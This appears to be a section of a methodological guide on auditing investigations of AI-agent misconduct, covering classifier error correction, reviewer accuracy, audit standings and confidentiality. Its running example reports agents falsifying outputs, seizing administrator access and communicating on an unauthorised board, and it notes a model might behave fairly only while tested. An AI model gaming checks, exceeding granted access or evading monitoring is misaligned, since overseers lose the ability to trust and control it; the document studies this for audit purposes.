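The correction for a faulty scorer also works for a classifier's counts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it in the form that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which also applies to medical screening tests:

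true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of all other items that it leaves unflagged.

The 96 transcripts with falsified outputs were 7.4% of the total. Suppose that the investigators' follow-up work removed all the false positives, so that the specificity is 1, and that the sweep caught 80% of the real cases. The 80% is an assumption made for this example, because nobody has published a measurement of it. The formula then gives:

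true rate = (0.074 + 1 − 1)/(0.8 + 1 − 1) = 0.074/0.8 ≈ 0.09

The true rate would be about 9%, or 120 transcripts, instead of 7%. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 7.8% | 101 |
| 80% | 100% | 9.2% | 120 |
| 50% | 100% | 14.8% | 192 |
| 80% | 98% | 6.9% | 90 |
| 80% | 95% | 3.2% | 41 |

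The last two rows show what would happen if the follow-up had missed some false positives. As with a scorer, false positives distort the result most when the behaviour is rare. The search for agents that considered alerting humans produced at most seven false positives in about 1,300 transcripts. Its specificity was therefore above 99%, but between 40% and 70% of its hits were wrong.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the classifier's error rates. If a classifier with a specificity of 70% flags 30% of the transcripts, the formula gives a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. Lee and colleagues calculate that an auditor would need about 200 hand-labelled examples to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide for that estimate, assuming a sensitivity of 90%.

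Auditors should also be careful about reusing error rates measured on one model's output to correct results for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to the same biology questions. For one judge, the denominator of the correction formula was 0.18 with the first model's answers and 0.53 with the second's. Dividing by 0.18 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than five. In one comparison where Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An auditor who had measured a sweep's accuracy on transcripts from OpenAI's internal research model would therefore need to measure it again on transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol.

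### How accurate AI reviewers have been in tests

Published tests have produced very different results, partly because the tasks differed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent, a tool from Transluce that has AI models search transcripts for a described behaviour. People checked 31 to 49 flagged runs from each of three benchmarks and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. The 100% figure came from only 31 runs, so the true share of false alarms on that benchmark could still be almost 10%. The researchers did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because misses are much harder to check for in long, complex transcripts.

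*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) measured both kinds of error, but for models doing a different job, which was to find faulty tasks in a 50-task benchmark about airline customer service. A manual review had found 25 faulty tasks.

| Reviewer | Faulty tasks found | Sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

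Both models would be useful for listing possibly faulty tasks for people to check. But an auditor who reported GPT-5's count unchecked would say that 70% of the tasks were faulty, whereas the manual review put the share at 50%.

The best result comes from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations. They used Inspect Scout to find cases where a model refused a cybersecurity task. A keyword search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they used an AI model instead. Its yes-or-no answers had an F1 score of 0.998 when checked against 400 hand-labelled examples. (F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of actual refusals that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.) The guide names GPT-5 as the model under test but attributes the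 score to Claude Sonnet 4, so readers can't tell which model's answers were scored.

A refusal is usually obvious, and Dubois and colleagues caution that AI reviewers do better with explicit signals than with subtle ones. Accuracy can therefore vary within one project. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, reports that one of its AI annotators failed on two rare labels, both of which required judging whether an idea had come from the person or the chatbot. A more capable model passed on both. An auditor who had tested only the average accuracy over all the labels could have missed this failure. In an investigation like the one at OpenAI, each of the twelve sweeps would need its own test.

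### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is for people to label a random sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the model's. As with a scorer, the sample must include transcripts that the model did not flag. If the tampering sweep caught 80% of the real cases, it missed about 24 among the roughly 1,200 transcripts without a confirmed case. A random sample of 100 of these transcripts would contain about two missed cases on average, with a one-in-eight chance of containing none. At two million tokens per transcript, reading the sample would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

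Labelling short sections instead of whole transcripts makes this practical, but most sections will contain nothing of interest. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader search that catches almost anything related, then labelling its results by hand. The auditor could also collect real cases from a source other than the sweep. In the Hugging Face incident, several agents announced on the message board that they had reproduced the falsification technique. The investigators could have collected these announcements, confirmed them in the transcripts and counted how many the sweep had flagged. This would probably overestimate the share of all cases that the sweep catches, since agents that announce their success are easier to catch than those that keep quiet.

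Auditors should decide in advance how accurate the tool has to be. *τ-Multilingual* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, uses an AI judge's results only if the judge's precision and recall both exceed 0.75 and it passes two other tests. A judge with a recall of 0.75 still misses a quarter of the real cases, which would be too many in a search for dangerous behaviour.

Planting cases takes less work than labelling hundreds of transcripts. The auditor writes the behaviour into copies of real transcripts and checks whether the tool flags it. If the tool catches 40 of 50 planted cases, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. Correcting for that sensitivity would put the rate of falsified outputs between about 8% and 11%. Realistic cases are hard to write and require people who understand the behaviour well. If the planted cases are too obvious, the test will overstate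 the tool's sensitivity.

Planted cases can also reveal favouritism. The auditor could give the model the same passage twice, once labelled as the work of GPT-5.6 Sol and once as the work of another company's model, and compare the ratings. The auditor would need many pairs, because ratings vary by chance. A deceptive model might recognise the test and rate fairly only while being tested.

In blind double reading, two people label the same passages without seeing each other's answers or the model's. A reader who has already seen the model's explanation may simply accept it. Double reading takes twice the labour, but it shows whether the definition is clear enough to apply. If the two readers often disagree about what counts as interest in tampering, a precise percentage from the model means little.

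A second model from another developer can catch errors specific to the first. CAISI has three different models review each transcript and give a confidence score, reasons and the relevant message numbers, then averages the scores. But averaging can hide a warning from a single model. If one model gives a 9 out of 10 and the other two give a 2, the average is 4.3, below CAISI's cut-off of 5. In an audit, it would be safer to have a person read every transcript on which the models seriously disagree.

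Agreement between models is limited evidence that their labels are correct, because models can make the same errors. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed well on one set of labels, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But in the test on airline tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 tasks, and the published counts imply that six or seven of these were sound, compared with about four if the models' errors had been unrelated.

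Using a second model adds another large computing bill, and the developer has to agree to its use. OpenAI would have good reason not to send its raw transcripts to Anthropic or Google. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own premises would avoid that, but the model might be less capable. Wijk and colleagues do not explain whether they could have used another company's model.

The easiest safeguard is to keep every prompt, model version and output, and to note which outputs a person read. Wijk and colleagues report that they no longer remember some of the sweeps from their first visit. They also used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by subject, and never inspected exactly what surrounding text it had received. With complete records, they or another auditor could have checked this later. The model version matters because OpenAI supplied GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity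 filters off, and a "rail-free" version for some of the work. Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole set-up whenever the model changes.

These records contain passages from confidential transcripts, so a developer may insist on keeping them on its own premises. The auditor can still take away a hash of the full set to detect later changes.

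## How audit reports should state what was taken on trust

An audit report can use the same wording for results that the auditor checked and claims that the auditor only heard from the company. For example, an auditor might write "The company logs every run" after planting 60 test runs and finding them all in the log, or after an engineer said so in an interview. A reader who can't tell the difference will probably assume that the auditor checked.

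### Five standings a statement can have

Auditors can prevent this confusion by putting each important statement into one of five categories, based on how they came to rely on it. The examples come from the Hugging Face investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

| Standing | What the auditor did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Ran a check that could have shown the statement to be false | The agents in the final set of transcripts wrote almost all the messages on the board |
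| Partly tested | Ran a check that was weak or covered only some cases | No agent managed to alter the board before OpenAI copied it |
| Attested by the developer | Obtained a formal statement from the company | The transcripts were unredacted |
| Stated by the developer | Heard or read the claim, with no formal commitment behind it | The internal research model was not intended for production |
| Out of scope | Agreed not to examine the matter | Whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective |

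When auditors state which claims they checked and which they took on trust, readers can see whom they are relying on and whether anyone would have noticed a mistake. Readers still can't tell from this whether a claim is true. OpenAI may well be right about the purpose of its research model, and an auditor's test can give the wrong answer.

An attestation differs from an ordinary statement mainly because the company has to answer for it if it proves false, whereas a remark in an interview may be one engineer's best guess. "Partly tested" is the easiest label to abuse, because almost any check would qualify, so an auditor who uses it should explain what the check would have missed. For instance, the investigators searched the transcripts for attempts to change the board, but they had no transcripts from the week before OpenAI made its copy.

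### Where a reader could mistake one standing for another

Wijk and colleagues mark most of these differences in their wording. They write "we found" or "we believe" for their own results, "OpenAI attested" or "OpenAI stated" for the company's claims, and "out of scope" for matters they had agreed not to examine. The reporting is careful, but many qualifications are in the report's more than 120 footnotes, and a reader could still misread it in several places.

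The investigators write that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted and were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, but that it "stated" the date of the board's copy and the purpose of the research model. Their section on process and limitations uses both words without defining either, so readers have to guess whether OpenAI did anything more before attesting to a claim than before stating one.

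The phrase "our understanding is" doesn't tell readers where a claim came from. Wijk and colleagues use it in one footnote to say that OpenAI never implemented the transcript check that the agents feared. Readers can't tell whether the investigators saw the configuration files, for example, or heard this from a researcher. Another footnote states the same claim as fact, and the summary near the start says that the agents were incorrect, so the claim looks most certain in the part that most people read.

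The report does not attribute some of its claims. For example, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage of the package store on 4 July, according to the report, and this led to a security investigation the next day. The investigators had seen only one transcript from before 6 July, so they presumably learned this from OpenAI. A nearby footnote refers readers to an OpenAI presentation for details, but confirming the claims in that presentation was out of scope.

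The investigators also use the word "verified" for more than they tested. They describe their set-up as using datasets "verified to contain the vast majority of agent communication and activity". Their message tracing is good evidence that the transcripts covered most of the activity on the board, but they relied largely on OpenAI's estimate of how much of the communication through the package store was on that board.

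Auditors can also give an opinion on a question they did not assess. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, which were off during the test, would have prevented the attack. But they add that the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is a reasonable guess, but a journalist could easily quote it as a finding.

### A register of inherited assumptions

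An auditor can collect the assumptions that matter most in a register, with one row for each. This is more practical than labelling every sentence, which would make a long report unreadable. To find these assumptions, the auditor can ask what would have to be false for each conclusion to fail. The table lists six from the Hugging Face investigation, including some that the investigators partly tested, because a weakly tested assumption is still taken mostly on trust.

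| Assumption | Source | Test done | Result | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed nothing from the transcripts | OpenAI, attested | Investigators watched for signs of redaction | They noticed none | Findings that agents did not do something, such as alert a human, lose much of their support |
| The investigators were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI, attested | They read one transcript from before 6 July | An agent gained administrator access and found an earlier message board | The account of the attack leaves out part of its preparation |
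| No agent had administrator access to the package store before 26 June | OpenAI, stated | None, as this was out of scope | None | The period under investigation starts too late |
| The copied board holds at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the store | OpenAI's estimate | Investigators searched the transcripts for other channels | Consistent with the estimate | The message counts are too low, and message tracing says less about the agents' overall activity |
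| OpenAI ran ExploitGym without a judge | Not given, probably OpenAI | None reported | None | The agents were right to expect a transcript check, and falsified outputs could have affected their scores |
| The research model was not intended for production | OpenAI, stated | None reported | None | Customers might have received a model that had attacked another company |

The last column helps the auditor decide what to test next. If the research model was meant for release, the account of the attack would stay the same, but the public would have much more reason to worry. If OpenAI had edited the transcripts, several findings would be in doubt. Comparing a few transcripts with the originals would take little time, so an auditor with time for only one more check should probably choose that one.

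A register also shows how many assumptions a conclusion depends on. If a conclusion depends on six independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A reader who finds the six in separate footnotes might accept each one and never consider the combined risk. In practice the assumptions aren't independent, because most of them came from OpenAI, and several could be wrong because the same employee was badly informed.

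The auditor should date the register and update it. Wijk and colleagues published on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI released its own technical report. They had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and confirming its claims was out of scope. Readers who saw both reports could easily have thought that the investigators had approved OpenAI's. An updated register could list any claim in the company's report that supports or contradicts a row in the register.

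### How other audits report missing evidence

Financial auditors have a small set of standard conclusions. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), the auditor's report contains either an opinion on the accounts as a whole or a statement that the auditor cannot express one. PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires an auditor who departs from a clean opinion to give the reasons. The international standard, IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, has three kinds of modified opinion: a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer of opinion.

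In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a particular matter. The Center for Audit Quality (2020), which represents American auditors of public companies, quotes the rule that auditors give a qualified opinion when a lack of evidence or restrictions on the audit's scope prevent a clean one, but they have decided not to issue a disclaimer. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are wrong in a way that affects them as a whole.

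Auditors also distinguish between two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance requires extensive work and leads to a positive conclusion, such as "the figure is fairly stated". ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), in which the Kenyan accountants' institute explains a new standard for sustainability reports, notes that limited assurance involves fewer procedures and leads to a negatively worded conclusion. The auditor usually writes that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figure is wrong.

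The hypothetical company's 12% success rate on cyberattack tasks could receive any of these conclusions:

- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the model succeeded in 12% of attempts, under the definition in the appendix."
- **Limited assurance:** "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the 12% is wrong."
- **Qualified:** "Except for the ten tasks with a faulty network tool, the 12% is correct under that definition."
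- **Adverse:** "The 12% is wrong, because the company left out 20 runs, most of them successful."
- **Disclaimer:** "The company did not let us inspect the transcripts, so we express no opinion on the 12%."

The wording of limited assurance is easy to misuse. An accountant who gives limited assurance has planned procedures to look for errors. Wijk and colleagues use much like the same wording when they write that they noticed no evidence of redaction, but they do not describe any test designed to detect it. An auditor who writes "we found no evidence" should therefore explain in the next sentence how they looked.

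IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* is the general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, and is probably the closest existing model for an AI audit. It includes guidance on describing the criteria the auditor applied, which for the 12% would include the metric definition. An Indian standard with similar wording, reproduced by the tax website TaxGuru, covers cases in which the auditor can obtain neither level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must then disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

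Financial auditors normally watch a company count its stock. When the timing of the work makes this impossible, guidance quoted in the PCAOB's *AI 23* (the letters stand for "auditing interpretation") lets them leave the problem out of their report if they can satisfy themselves by another method. This rule would be risky for AI auditors to copy, because they lack accountants' long experience of which substitutes work. Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they traced messages to find out whether OpenAI's own search had been good enough. They were right to report both the restriction and the substitute, because readers may disagree about how well the tracing worked.

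The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits that more closely resemble AI audits. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal obligation, following the method in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. An auditor who could not examine something must explain why. The platform may remove confidential information from the public version, but it must send the complete report, with its reasons for the removals, to the European Commission and its national regulator.

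AI auditors could give a separate conclusion on each claim. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could give a fairly firm answer on which models took part, because their transcripts covered almost all the agents on the board. They would need to qualify their answer on the sequence of events for the days before 6 July. They could give at most limited assurance on whether agents tried to deceive humans, because they relied on an AI reader whose error rate nobody had measured. They describe all their answers as "preliminary", which is honest, but they do not say which are weakest.

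The accounting phrase "presented fairly" would be harder to adopt, because it refers to a reporting framework and AI has no equivalent. An AI auditor who wrote that a safety claim was "fairly presented" would be invoking the authority of accountancy without comparable rules to apply. It would be better to state the exact claim and the criteria used to judge it, even if the sentence is clumsy.

### Who decides what the public can read

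An auditor can correctly report which claims it checked and which it took on trust, and still have to leave out the evidence. The most important arrangements in 2026 have quite different terms. The Anthropic terms below come from a Reuters report carried by CNA and from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo's terms come from its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

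| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the auditor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | Any non-public information, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work | A description in language agreed with OpenAI, and a summary statement |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data and model architecture | What kind of information is missing, and whether METR thinks the removal was justified |
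| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Anthropic also gave up the right to veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so readers of a SecureBio report can't rule out that Anthropic would have blocked a harsher one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the current review.

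Whether non-public facts are disclosed or withheld by default matters as much as the list of exceptions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Under that procedure, a non-public fact stays secret unless the company agrees to release it. If the company instead has a right of redaction, it must deliberately remove the fact, and the auditor can record that it did so.

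On the first page of their report, Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they explicitly note it, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This means that the investigators point out every removal they considered important, not that OpenAI removed nothing important. For example, in the answer on which models took part, they note that OpenAI removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The statement is still valuable because OpenAI could have refused to let them describe a redaction, in which case readers would have seen a different statement.

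The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets and used angle brackets for passages they were unsure how to interpret. They were so unsure about one passage that they published no paraphrase of it. Readers can tell which words are the agent's own, but they can't check a paraphrase against the original. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had tended to describe agents too charitably, an auditor limited to thirty quotations should save them for passages where the exact words affect the conclusion.

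The investigators submitted six versions between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI responded with four rounds of feedback, redactions or edits. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis, but the investigators say they made those changes themselves in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also disclose that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. A redaction notice can't record this kind of influence, but an auditor could keep every draft and let another independent body compare the first with the last.

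Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was off for two days. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if the monitor's records show the gap. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

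This rule keeps unsupported staff claims out of the report, because each claim must be attested or independently established. But it lets OpenAI keep out an embarrassing remark if Apollo has no other evidence for it. A refusal to attest is also hard to interpret, since OpenAI might decline because the claim is false, because it is true, or because nobody has time to check. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

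### The case for confidentiality and the evaluators' proposals

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is realistic because METR works inside both companies. Auditors are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key it used for public models and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an auditor that held the design of an unreleased model would be a much more attractive target.

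This argument is strongest for technical details that a competitor could copy. It hardly applies to the fact that a test failed or that the company refused an interview. Some cases are difficult because the same detail can be both a trade secret and a reason for concern. For instance, how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down is commercially interesting, but it also determines whether reading the model's written reasoning is an adequate safeguard.

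Anthropic's chief executive called in September for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had also endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' sources say both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position in some of the talks had apparently softened. Anthropic disputes that this account describes all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. That clause could be harmless or very restrictive, depending on what the company counts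 as confidential.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters reports that a measure was under discussion to have company employees watch embedded evaluators as they worked. That would conflict with private interviews, and an engineer is unlikely to criticise a safeguard in front of a colleague. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent checks, broad access to models and protection of auditors from retaliation. Under OpenAI's published principles, companies and assessors would agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Agreeing on the scope in advance makes it harder for either side to drop an awkward question later, but it excludes problems that nobody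 expected.

Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator receives the full report and can judge the redactions, which can help settle some of these disputes. The White House Accord has no comparable mechanism. Until it has one, a second auditor under the same duty of confidentiality could read the full report and publish a short opinion on whether the redactions change the conclusions.

### Reporting formats that already exist

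When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, separates a synopsis of Anthropic's case and its redactions from METR's own assessment. Readers are therefore less likely to mistake the company's argument for the reviewer's opinion. In the assessment, METR considers separately whether Anthropic's report gives enough information and whether its analysis is rigorous. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and each review has an appendix on the review process. Without the version dates, a company could revise a document after the review and still cite the reviewer's approval. METR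 also promised to update its review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinions.

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 included a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and METR asked Anthropic for similar assurances later that year. A checklist puts the assurances in one place, so readers can see how much the auditor accepted from the company. A complete register of what was taken on trust also has to include what the auditor tested and what would follow if an assurance proved false.

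*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage, close to a disclaimer, about METR's early work on GPT-4, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to the passage, ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning (further training) before anyone could reliably judge the risky capabilities of the released version. This was more useful than a general warning about limitations because it named the missing tests and the conclusion that depended on them.

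Two proposals from 2025 are meant to make reports more uniform. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, could help an auditor check whether a developer has described a test in enough detail. Even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat the test, since the model, the tasks or the surrounding software may be private. Audit cards cover who the auditor is, the audit's scope and methods, the auditor's access, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the audit. A card for the audit by Wijk and colleagues would state that they worked on OpenAI's premises with data that OpenAI extracted.

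STREAM and audit cards therefore serve different purposes, and an auditor could use both. Neither is designed to trace a conclusion back to the claims it depends on, so the auditor would still need to attach a register. For the Hugging Face investigation, a six-row register fits on about a page, and every entry comes from material that OpenAI had already allowed the investigators to publish.
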